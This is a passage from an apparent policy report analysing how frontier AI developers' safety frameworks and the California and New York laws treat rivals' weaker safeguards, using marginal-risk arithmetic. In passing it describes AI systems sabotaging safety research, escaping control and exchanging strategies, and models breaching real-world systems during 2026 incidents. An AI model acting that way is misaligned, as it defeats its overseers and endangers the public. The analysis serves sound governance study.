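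The new structure also changes what happens when Anthropic knows little about its rivals. Under the footnote, Anthropic had no grounds to lower its requirements if it couldn't tell whether a rival was careless. Now it has no duty to do more if it can't tell whether its rivals are careful. Since companies keep both their internal models and their security private, this change of default may matter more than any of the wording about competitors.

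One advantage of the new arrangement is that Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whatever its rivals do. The report must state whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the industry standard for that threshold. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk only if it used the footnote.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. It had struggled to show whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of its higher requirements were very hard for one company to meet. Anthropic wrote that it could have solved the last problem by defining those requirements so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

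Anthropic's evidence that the requirements could not be met is weaker than it looks. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible", but at the research automation threshold it recommends security roughly equal to Level 4, which Williams and Freund treat as the counterpart of the old policy's standard. Anthropic had warned that more might be needed at that threshold. Still, RAND's judgement about Level 5 doesn't show that Level 4 was impossible.

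### When Anthropic would delay

Anthropic did keep some promises to delay development and deployment, in an appendix on competitors. They apply to what it calls "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the research automation threshold. What it promises depends on where its rivals stand:

| Situation when Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
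| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival that has one, or soon will, can make such an argument | To delay as needed until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs, as far as it can tell |
| At least one of those rivals can't make such an argument | No promise to delay |
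| It can't tell which situation it is in | To use its best judgement |

The developer in this report's opening example is in the third row. Its rival has reached the same stage with weaker protections, so under Anthropic's policy the developer could continue without breaking any promise to delay.

Because of the word "every" in the second row, one rival with weak protections is enough to release Anthropic from that promise. If three rivals protect their models very well and a fourth doesn't, Anthropic has no duty to delay until it matches the three. OpenAI's clause would still require OpenAI to keep its protections stronger than the fourth company's. Anthropic's clause sets no minimum relative to its rivals, although Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

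A close race would usually leave Anthropic without a duty to delay, even if everyone in it were fairly careful. If Anthropic reached the threshold first and expected a rival three months later, it couldn't claim clear evidence that no rival would soon get there. The duty would then apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence that the rival could make a convincing argument for the safety of a model it hadn't finished. Even a rival that sincerely intended to make that argument might have no evidence of it to show yet.

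Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. It hopes the commitments will help prevent an accidental race to the bottom, to the extent that other developers also invest in demonstrating that they are careful. Two careful companies that lack this evidence about each other might both be willing to wait for better safeguards, yet neither would have a duty to. Through an auditor they both trusted, each could give the other the evidence it needs, and neither could then use its ignorance of the other as a reason to continue.

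Good conduct by others can also reduce what the industry standard requires. Anthropic would base the level of security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. If a state and its companies joined such a regime, a developer inside it would no longer have to treat them as threats to its model weights.

### What counts as a significant lead

The promise in the first row is the closest thing left to the old commitment to pause, and its length depends on what counts as a "significant lead", which Anthropic doesn't define. It doesn't say how many months ahead it would have to be, or what measure of capability it would use to compare itself with a rival. The duty is also easier to end than to start, because Anthropic needs "clear evidence" about its rivals before the duty begins, but the duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant.

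Delaying shrinks the lead that justifies the delay. If Anthropic is nine months ahead, regards any lead over three months as significant, and stops completely, its promise to delay expires after about six months. If the security it needs takes a year to build, the work will be half finished by then. If Anthropic regarded a one-month lead as significant, it could wait about eight months, which still wouldn't be enough.

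Leads are also likely to shrink faster at this threshold than before it. A rival that doubled its pace by automating research would cover nine months of ordinary progress in four and a half months. Anthropic might then be required to pause for a few weeks.

Anthropic judges all of this itself, and no outsider has to agree that the lead is gone. Its Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and normally the officer and the chief executive make the final decision on development plans. A forecast that a rival will catch up could end the duty months before the predicted date, and the people making the forecast would be the ones who wanted to resume work.

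### Matching a rival's better safeguards

Anthropic made another promise that applies at any level of capability. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a measure that reduces the main risks significantly better than its own measures do, and it could adopt that measure at comparable effort or cost, it will make a significant effort to match or exceed it.

Anthropic's clause is the opposite of OpenAI's, under which a rival's conduct can only lower the safeguards that OpenAI requires. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's clause supports a race to the top, and would like other companies to copy it. It also avoids the problem with "every", since one good example is enough.

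The cost condition covers more than cheap measures, because it compares Anthropic's costs with its rival's. If a rival spends $200 million on a new kind of secure data centre and Anthropic could build one for about the same, the measure qualifies. If the rival owns its data centres and Anthropic rents space, Anthropic's costs might be far higher and it could decline. Anthropic also has to know about the measure, and companies don't usually publish the details of their best security. Even when all the conditions are met, Anthropic promises only to try, and says it "will not necessarily delay" in the meantime.

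### When the decision rests on marginal risk

The baseline argument from the footnote survives in the rules for Risk Reports. If Anthropic finds that systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own marginal risk is relatively low, it must report four further things:

- what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
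- how far the comparison influenced its assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation

The last item is what remains of Anthropic's promise to lobby the US government. The footnote required Anthropic to invest significantly in making the case, and now it has to report what it did. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic says it will strive to advance its recommendations through policy advocacy, and it aims to publish proposals for regulation that would become stricter as the risk grew. Williams and Freund argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, then by Anthropic's own logic it should be pushing harder for the laws that would bring that action about.

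When marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is a stronger check than anything in OpenAI's clause, because either body can withhold its consent, while OpenAI's board can only step in afterwards.

A decision can still avoid that check. An argument can contribute "partly" to a decision, which triggers the extra reporting, without playing a "major" role, and Anthropic doesn't specify who decides how large the role was. The company might also conclude that the benefits justify the risk without any comparison with rivals, and would then need neither the four items nor the two approvals.

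The policy also doesn't make clear whether the board and the Trust would have to approve before a powerful research model was in use or could do so when the next Risk Report was ready. They approve a Risk Report, and Anthropic publishes these every three to six months, not with every model. It may begin using such a model between reports and explain in the next one how it made that decision. At twice the normal pace of progress, six months would bring a year's worth of advances.

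### What Anthropic still owes at the threshold

Anthropic promises to research better security, keep central logs of its AI development, assess Claude and run internal attacks on its own safeguards, whatever other companies do. These promises are weaker than the word "unilateral" suggests, because they come largely from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic can revise these goals, though it says it will try to avoid making one less ambitious just because it has failed to reach it.

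Some of the goals were also modest. One was to launch unconventional security projects, which is much easier than finishing them. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after publishing the list, Anthropic had met that goal and replaced it with more detailed ones. Williams and Freund add that the policy leaves unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its unilateral commitments.

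The firmest duties concern disclosure. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports. At this threshold it must also have an outside expert review a report, but only if the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete version and publishes an assessment, which can criticize the company.

The clearest loss is the affirmative case, which required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic can present all the same evidence in a Risk Report, but it may now report that the risk is high, argue that the benefits justify it, and carry on. Under the earlier requirement, reporting a high risk would have meant that Anthropic had failed to make its affirmative case.

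The old duty would also have applied earlier, at the lower threshold where a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Shortly before abolishing that threshold, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although it had determined that the model did not reach the threshold. It had promised such reports for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. So some of the analysis continued without the requirement, but Anthropic no longer had to show that it had made the risk acceptable.

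### Changes after February

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the three competitor scenarios word for word, but changes elsewhere in the policy affect how they work.

In April Anthropic added a preface to them, stating that they don't prevent it from being cautious in other circumstances and that it would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer in cases they don't cover. Anthropic regards this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The preface is a useful statement of intent, but it doesn't oblige the company to do anything, since Anthropic could consider pausing and decide against it without breaking its word.

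Later that month Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power. The Trust can now request an external review of any Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. The company also has to brief it regularly. The Trust's approval of a marginal-risk decision is therefore more meaningful, because the Trust can get an independent opinion first.

The July revision redefined the threshold at which the promises to delay begin. Anthropic no longer measures the acceleration against the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. If progress had already sped up for other reasons, triggering the promises would now take a larger acceleration, unless Anthropic's models could replace its whole research staff.

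In July, Anthropic also slightly reduced internal scrutiny of its Risk Reports. It had promised to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now shows them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with a few redactions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. But in version 3.0 it had relied on employees who read the complete reports to complain if it removed too much from the public version, and there may now be fewer of them.

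### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Some people concluded from version 3.0 that Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund report the complaint that Anthropic had made its commitment to pause look more binding than it was, and they agree that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it. The layout of the old policy supports their view. The 2025 version opened with Anthropic's "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The exception for rivals was on page 13, in a footnote to a paragraph about amendments, and the executive summary didn't mention it.

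Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, replied that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. This is accurate as a reading of the policy's text. Williams and Freund write that the footnote made all of the old commitments conditional in principle. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and they quote him as calling the move away from implied unilateral commitments "the biggest change" in the new version.

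A weakness in the reply is that Anthropic didn't use the exception it had warned people about. The footnote covered a rival that was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards and creating a serious risk. Version 3.0 instead justified the change by describing a situation in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, and Anthropic wrote that this "has not yet arisen". It relied on its general power to amend the policy, so it never had to show that a rival had met the footnote's conditions. In the same passage it described its previous policy as one that applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That summary leaves out the footnote's exception, so it is understandable that readers missed it too.

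People also disagreed about whether if-then commitments had ever implied that a company would pause even if its rivals didn't. In the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, one commenter quoted the words "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" from an earlier piece on such commitments. The commenter granted that this didn't explicitly mean a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange to read it as containing an unstated exception for rivals that weren't delaying. An earlier comment had pointed out that the same piece discussed escape clauses and the expectation that change would come mainly through government policy. The exchange helps explain why informed people understood the idea differently, but it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic promised, which depends on Anthropic's own text.

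Anthropic didn't break its rules, because they allowed it to change them. But it withdrew an assurance that people had reasonable grounds to rely on, and it did so before the circumstances it had named as a reason for withdrawing it arose. A company can have the right to do that and still deserve less trust when it makes its next commitment. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's ability to rebuild that trust will depend on whether it follows the new policy.

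They defend the decision by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused when it couldn't meet the requirements, but then it would have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and later used the footnote, but this would have tempted it to argue that its marginal contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add new measures, which is what it did. They prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than making a promise that a company won't keep.

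Their objection to the footnote applies to the new policy too. If Anthropic finds that the risk across the industry is high, it can still justify going ahead by arguing that its own share is small, and it has the same incentive to reach that conclusion. The new policy differs in adding board and Trust approval and more reporting, which make a bad argument harder to get through. Anthropic could have added both to the old policy without giving up the commitment.

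Williams and Freund also acknowledge that the old commitment had advantages over a Risk Report. Breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was real. They expect a report that finds unacceptable risk but defends going ahead to draw much less attention. They are less worried about this than others are, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

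They also think Anthropic could have promised more regardless of what its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. Neither would have required Anthropic to stop while others continued, so its argument for the rewrite, which was about the disadvantages of acting alone, doesn't easily rule them out.

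## Similar provisions at other developers, and the legal duties on changing a framework

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no clause like OpenAI's, under which a developer acknowledges that it is lowering its safeguards because a rival's are inadequate. Google DeepMind takes other developers' safeguards into account when it judges its own, including at its research thresholds. Meta has no rule about rivals' lapses, but some of its tests measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. xAI doesn't mention rivals' conduct.

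### Google DeepMind: matching other models

In the overview of its current framework, Google DeepMind writes that adopting certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This statement is about how well the safeguards work, and Google DeepMind could still adopt them alone. However, Google DeepMind also takes rivals into account in its rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

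For misuse, one factor is what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google DeepMind reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This is OpenAI's baseline argument, but Google DeepMind doesn't promise to rigorously confirm the rival's lapse or to stay more protective than it.

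Google DeepMind's list of factors for research models doesn't mention other developers. It covers how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will use the model, how prone the model is to misbehave, and how often related incidents have happened. The omission looks deliberate, because the glossary draws the same contrast between the two kinds of safety case. It is also sensible, since a rival's lapse doesn't make Google's own research agents safer. But the list only gives examples, and the final test is whether the company has kept "the increase in likelihood of harm" from a deployment acceptably low. If a rival had already made the harm likely, Google DeepMind could argue that its own deployment increased that likelihood very little.

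Google DeepMind's rules on security also mention rivals explicitly. They set two levels for AI research capability. A model reaches the first when the company has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 3 on RAND's scale for such a model. A model reaches the second when it can fully automate a team's research at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind recommends Level 4 for that model and adds that the whole field must adopt that level of security.

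In both cases it can accept the risk with weaker security if it judges that security adequate for another reason. One reason it gives is that its measures "match or exceed" those applied to other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. The developer in this report's opening example could rely on that wording because its rival has weaker protections.

Google DeepMind therefore only has to match other models, and it doesn't specify which ones. If three developers had reached Level 4 and a fourth was at Level 2, the text wouldn't rule out Google DeepMind settling for Level 2, although the company would still have to defend that level as adequate.

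Nothing obliges Google DeepMind to copy a rival's better safeguards, but good conduct by rivals can have a small effect. If every comparable model had stronger security than Google's, the company could no longer use the comparison to justify falling short and would need another reason.

The public might never learn that Google DeepMind had relied on the comparison. The company "aims" to inform the appropriate government authorities when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A model whose risk it has judged acceptable may not fit that description. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability, as this provision does.

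### Meta: what counts as new

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which reached its second version in April 2026, covers a catastrophic outcome only if it is "net new", meaning that people couldn't currently bring it about using existing tools other than general-purpose AI. A rival's careless release of a chatbot therefore can't remove a danger from Meta's list. Even if the chatbot already helps novices make a chemical weapon, for example, that outcome is still net new.

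Meta uses a different baseline in its definition of uplift studies, which test how much a model helps people with a task. The control group may use textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". Suppose 5% of novices complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, 30% with a rival's public model and 33% with Meta's. Meta's model adds 28 percentage points compared with the internet alone, but only 3 compared with the rival's model. Meta doesn't explain which figure would decide the model's risk rating, so a rival's release could still make Meta's model look less dangerous.

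The older version left more room for this because it asked mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a company could argue that a model no better than its rival's wasn't unique. In April Meta changed the main test to whether the model would "substantially contribute", which means only that it is a material factor. The older test is still one of two routes to Meta's Critical rating. A model that was not rated Critical because a rival's model could do the same would still be rated High if it contributed substantially, and Meta would need validated safeguards before releasing it.

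The same revision relaxed the measures tied to the risk ratings. The measure for Critical changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the measure for High changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta recorded these changes in its change log and didn't attribute them to competitors.

Meta has also added a research threshold, under the heading of loss of control. It is concerned that AI development could accelerate until new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. It tests whether a model can do the research tasks of a senior engineer who improves AI at Meta, or whether progress has substantially accelerated. Meta considers it a reasonable sign of acceleration if a model saturates at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of their release. Further analysis then determines whether the model is High or Critical.

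At the Critical level, Meta promises heightened protection of the model's weights "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". This qualifier may give competition more influence than either baseline does. A company that expected strong security to delay it by a year could call the security commercially impracticable without having to show anything about a rival's safeguards.

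### xAI: no clause and no research threshold

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) contains no provision on rivals' conduct. It has no research automation threshold either, although it covers loss of control, a danger whose exact scenarios xAI calls "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". The company will go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

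This doesn't make xAI stricter than the others. A competitor-conduct clause is useful to a developer that might want to be released from a demanding promise, such as security against states, and xAI has made no such promise about automated research.

### The provisions compared

| Developer | What triggers the provision | What it permits | What the developer must disclose | Can it raise safeguards? |
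|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Lower safeguards in the same category, if still more protective than the rival's | The adjustment, publicly, and information to validate the comparison | No |
| Anthropic | At least one rival at or near the research threshold can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Continuing without a promise to delay | Its comparison with competitors, if it relies partly on low marginal risk | Yes, through a separate promise to try to match better measures at comparable cost |
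| Google DeepMind | Similar models have weak misuse safeguards, or security no better than its own | Weaker misuse safeguards, or security below the recommended level | Nothing specific to the public | Only indirectly, when others' better security removes an excuse |
| Meta | No rule on lapses, but existing AI models can count in uplift studies | Possibly a lower risk rating | Its reasons for deployment, with test results for comparable models | No specific rule, though it may reassess safeguards as industry practices change |
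| xAI | None | Nothing | Nothing | No |

OpenAI's clause is the only one that requires a public announcement whenever the developer uses it. Google DeepMind's provision is the easiest to use, because it is part of an ordinary risk assessment and requires the company only to match its rivals.

### Using a clause without telling anyone

In California, a developer could probably rely on some of these provisions lawfully without announcing it. The main duties in the state's SB 53 apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The central duty, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises it, is to "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version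 and a justification within 30 days. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), points out that the law doesn't define "material modification".

A developer that uses an exception already in its framework hasn't modified the framework, so the 30-day duty doesn't apply. It also still complies with the framework, provided it meets the exception's conditions. If Google DeepMind accepted Level 2 security for a research model because its rivals' security was no better, and judged that level adequate, it would be following its framework as written.

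A developer must publish changes to its framework but has no duty to announce a departure from it. The departure still violates the law. Lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. The lower figure is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue test. The state's Attorney General enforces the penalty, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

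The same maximum applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that had quietly reduced its security would therefore be safer saying nothing than claiming that nothing had changed. A company that wrongly stated that its safeguards were stronger than a competitor's could invoke the exception by arguing that it had reasonably relied on the limited information it had.

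Companies can most easily stay silent about models they use only internally. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model, but according to the legislative analysis, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. Developers send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The state might therefore learn that a laboratory was running an automated researcher with weak security without the public or the laboratory's competitors finding out.

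### Which document the law covers

A company can also choose which of its documents it is legally bound to follow. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, but the competitor-conduct clause is in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

If OpenAI lowered the security around an internal research model because of a rival and skipped the public acknowledgement that its competitor clause requires, it would break the Preparedness Framework, but not necessarily the separate document that SB 53 obliges it to follow. It could still face legal trouble if the change made that second document untrue. The document describes encrypting unreleased weights and requiring several people to approve access to them, so OpenAI would take a legal risk if it dropped those measures without changing the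 description. A regulator might also argue that the two documents should be read together, since OpenAI writes that together they "describe OpenAI's practices".

Anthropic has also published a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53, so similar doubts apply to promises that appear only in its Responsible Scaling Policy. There is less doubt at xAI, because its previous policy, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), states that the policy itself complies with the law.

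### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to govern what a developer did on reaching the threshold in November 2026. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish changes to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* adds that the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements in the documents it requires. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A repeated falsehood could therefore bring a larger fine than in California. A developer that properly used an existing exception would still have no change to publish.

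The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a different test, which is whether the risk is acceptable. xAI adopts the code's language when it promises to proceed only if "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable. A rival's conduct isn't part of that test, but the wording doesn't clearly exclude it. If "stemming from the model" covers all the harm that people do with the model, it doesn't matter that they could have used a rival's model instead. But if the phrase covers only harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened, a rival's lapse could make the risk look smaller.

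The first reading fits the words better. The code also lets a developer compare models to show that one is "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI uses this as a ground for not updating a safety report. The comparison helps a developer whose model resembles a safe one, so a rival's dangerous model would be no use. Information about rivals can still enter the assessment as evidence. OpenAI and xAI include market analysis among their sources, and a company might cite it to argue that attackers would go elsewhere. OpenAI says it records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, so the argument should be in writing, though OpenAI doesn't promise to publish all of it.

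These laws make rewriting a framework more visible than using an exception already in it. But a company has up to 30 days to publish a rewrite, which is enough time to build another generation of models at the pace OpenAI classes as Critical. If OpenAI rewrote only its Preparedness Framework, SB 53 might not require it to publish the change.

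## Does a rival's lapse make going ahead less risky?

The provisions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all draw on the baseline argument. It has three steps:

1. A rival has already created the danger, by building or releasing a capable system without adequate safeguards.
2. The danger is of a kind that a second source hardly enlarges.
3. A developer that lowers its own safeguards therefore adds little risk.

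The clauses go into most detail about step 1, but the argument depends just as much on step 2, which is roughly true of some dangers and false of others.

### Where the argument works best

If a company has published the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, anyone can download the model and the company can't recall it. Suppose a second developer has a model that is equally capable of this but is behind good filters. If it removed the filters, attackers would gain little that they didn't already have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly says that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible.

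Even when a rival has lapsed, going ahead still adds some risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for the risk of misuse to stay the same. Attackers must know about the careless rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The paper treats the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. An attacker may just use the chatbot they have heard of. And if one model is better at planning and the other at solving laboratory problems, the two together may help an attacker more than either would alone.

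The argument causes a bigger problem when several developers use it in turn. If five companies each release a model that raises novices' success rate by 3 percentage points over the most helpful model on the market, the rate goes up by 15 points, though no company added more than 3. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

A fixed baseline avoids the problem. OpenAI uses one to define High capability in biology, comparing the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021. A rival's newer chatbot can't make OpenAI's model look less capable on that test, though it can still affect which safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that fixed baselines are clear and consistent but could handicap development, depending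 on what other companies do. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers differ in whether they compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* adds that their policies don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

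### A second laboratory is a second way to disaster

A terrorist blocked by one company's filter can try another company's model, but an AI system that is sabotaging its developer's safety research is already inside that company, and whether it succeeds depends on the safeguards there. A developer may lose control of its automated researchers even if its rival does not. Each company that automates its research behind weak safeguards therefore creates a separate risk of catastrophe.

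Let q be the chance that the rival's systems cause a catastrophe, and p the chance that the developer's systems cause one if it goes ahead. If the two are independent, the world avoids catastrophe only when both laboratories do, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − q). The chance of a catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = q + p(1 − q)

If the developer stops, the chance is q. Going ahead adds p(1 − q).

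All the probabilities in this section are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If the risk from the rival (q) is 10% and the risk from the developer going ahead (p) is 8%, going ahead adds 0.08 × 0.9, or 7.2 percentage points, and raises the total from 10% to 17.2%. If the rival were perfectly safe, going ahead would add 8 points. The rival's lapse therefore makes going ahead less risky, but only by 0.8 of a point.

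In this example, the developer meets one of OpenAI's conditions but fails another. It is more protective than its rival, because its systems are less likely to cause a catastrophe. But it raises the overall risk by almost three quarters, which is a meaningful increase on any sensible reading. OpenAI requires both conditions, so its clause, applied honestly, wouldn't allow this developer to go ahead.

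The example compares going ahead with stopping, but a developer might instead be choosing between full and reduced safeguards. If full safeguards would cut the developer's own risk to 2%, the total risk would be 11.8%. Reducing the safeguards would add 5.4 percentage points.

Knowing that a developer is safer than its rival isn't enough to tell whether it meets the condition on overall risk. If the developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1% and its rival's is 2%, the developer adds about one percentage point to the overall risk, but if the chances are 40% and 50%, it adds twenty. Comparisons between companies are still attractive, partly because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is so hard to estimate, as Williams and colleagues explain.

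The formula also favors the baseline argument because it counts two catastrophes as no worse than one. That makes sense for human extinction, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm also covers disasters far short of extinction, and a second one would do further harm. For these harms, the rival's lapse does not reduce the risk the developer adds by going ahead. The expected number of disasters rises from 0.10 to 0.18, an increase equal to the developer's own 8% risk.

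Williams and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with smaller numbers. They say that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, two could double that chance (the formula gives 1.99%). They add that several escaped systems might exchange code and strategies or amplify each other's harmful behaviour. The total risk could then be higher than the formula gives.

The blog post *marginal risk is bs* imagines a virus laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. Its staff learn that another laboratory is just as careless, but the post argues that this obviously doesn't make their own conduct acceptable. The analogy is good for loss of control, though Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity do occasionally regard the added risk as low when several laboratories already work with the same virus, but under much stricter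 regulation than AI companies face.

Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones. Under one principle in European transport regulation, a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. OpenAI's clause bases its minimum on the rival with weaker safeguards, which is a much lower standard.

### If both would fail for the same reasons

A defender of the baseline argument can reply that the two risks aren't independent. The companies use similar technology, so a flaw in a common training method could lead both companies' systems to cause a catastrophe. If the rival's systems were going to cause a catastrophe anyway, the developer's failure wouldn't change the outcome.

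Let r be the chance that the developer's systems would also cause a catastrophe, given that the rival's do. Going ahead then adds p − qr to the overall chance of a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, r equals p and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

| Rival's risk (q) | Developer's risk (p) | Developer's risk if the rival fails (r) | Added by going ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
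| 10% | 8% | 8% (independent) | 7.2 points | 17.2% |
| 10% | 8% | 50% | 3 points | 13% |
| 10% | 8% | 80% | 0 points | 10% |
| 50% | 8% | 8% (independent) | 4 points | 54% |
| 90% | 8% | 8% (independent) | 0.8 points | 90.8% |

In the second row, shared causes cut the developer's contribution by more than half. Eliminating it, as in the third row, requires that the developer's systems never cause a catastrophe unless the rival's do too. That is a strong assumption, because many possible failures are specific to one company, such as a gap in its monitoring, an agent with too many permissions, or an error in one training run.

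The incidents of summer 2026 are some evidence for both views. After OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic said its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, Free Press Journal reported. Similar failures at two companies suggest that they share some causes. But the breaches were separate, and preventing OpenAI's wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's.

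A developer that relies on shared causes assumes that its systems resemble the rival's closely enough to fail for the same reasons. Any evidence that the rival's systems are dangerous is then evidence that its own are too. The developer should therefore raise its estimate of p, and perhaps decide that its own safeguards were never adequate.

If the two developers' risks are independent, the baseline argument succeeds only as q, the probability that the rival causes a catastrophe, approaches 100%. At 90%, the developer adds less than one percentage point to the total risk, but it must believe that its rival will probably cause a catastrophe. A developer that believed this would have far more urgent things to do than relax its own security, such as warning governments.

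Even then, the developer might be responsible for harm that would have happened without it. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would hold all the companies liable, because otherwise none of them would be.

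### If the first system settles the outcome

The other good reply appears in the comments on *marginal risk is bs*. The post argued that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of the risk is, naively, between a third and a tenth of the total. The author doubted that dividing an unacceptable extinction risk by three or ten would make it acceptable.

A commenter objected that this overstates the risk an extra developer adds if the first superintelligent system determines whether everyone survives. In the commenter's example, each developer independently has an 80% chance of building such a system, and each system has a 10% chance of being safe. If the first one is safe, it prevents dangerous ones from arising later, and if it isn't, everyone dies.

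With one developer, the chance of disaster is 72% (80% × 90%). With two, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%, so the chance of disaster is 86.4%. With three, the chance of disaster rises to 89.28%. The third developer adds only 2.88 points because its system matters only in the 4% of cases where the other two fail to build one.

The author conceded that the original estimate was too naive, and said it was more accurate when the risks were smaller. The commenter is right about the arithmetic and about a gap in the independent-risk formula, which assumes that a safe system at one company does nothing to protect the world from a dangerous one at another. But the third developer's contribution is so small mainly because somebody else is almost certain to build the system.

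In the earlier pair, with risks of 10% and 8%, the same assumption means that the safer company lowers the total risk by going ahead. If only the first system matters, and both companies are certain to finish and equally likely to finish first, the total risk is the average, 9%, compared with 10% if the safer company stopped. This supports the leadership argument, that the outcome is worse if careful developers stop alone, rather than the baseline argument. But the calculation leaves out anything that goes wrong before the decisive system arrives. In the months when both companies are using automated researchers, thieves could steal either company's models, and either company's systems could do serious damage that doesn't decide the final outcome.

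The author pointed out that if going first means an 80% risk of extinction, as in the commenter's example, nobody should want to go first. The companies would then be in what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the others would too.

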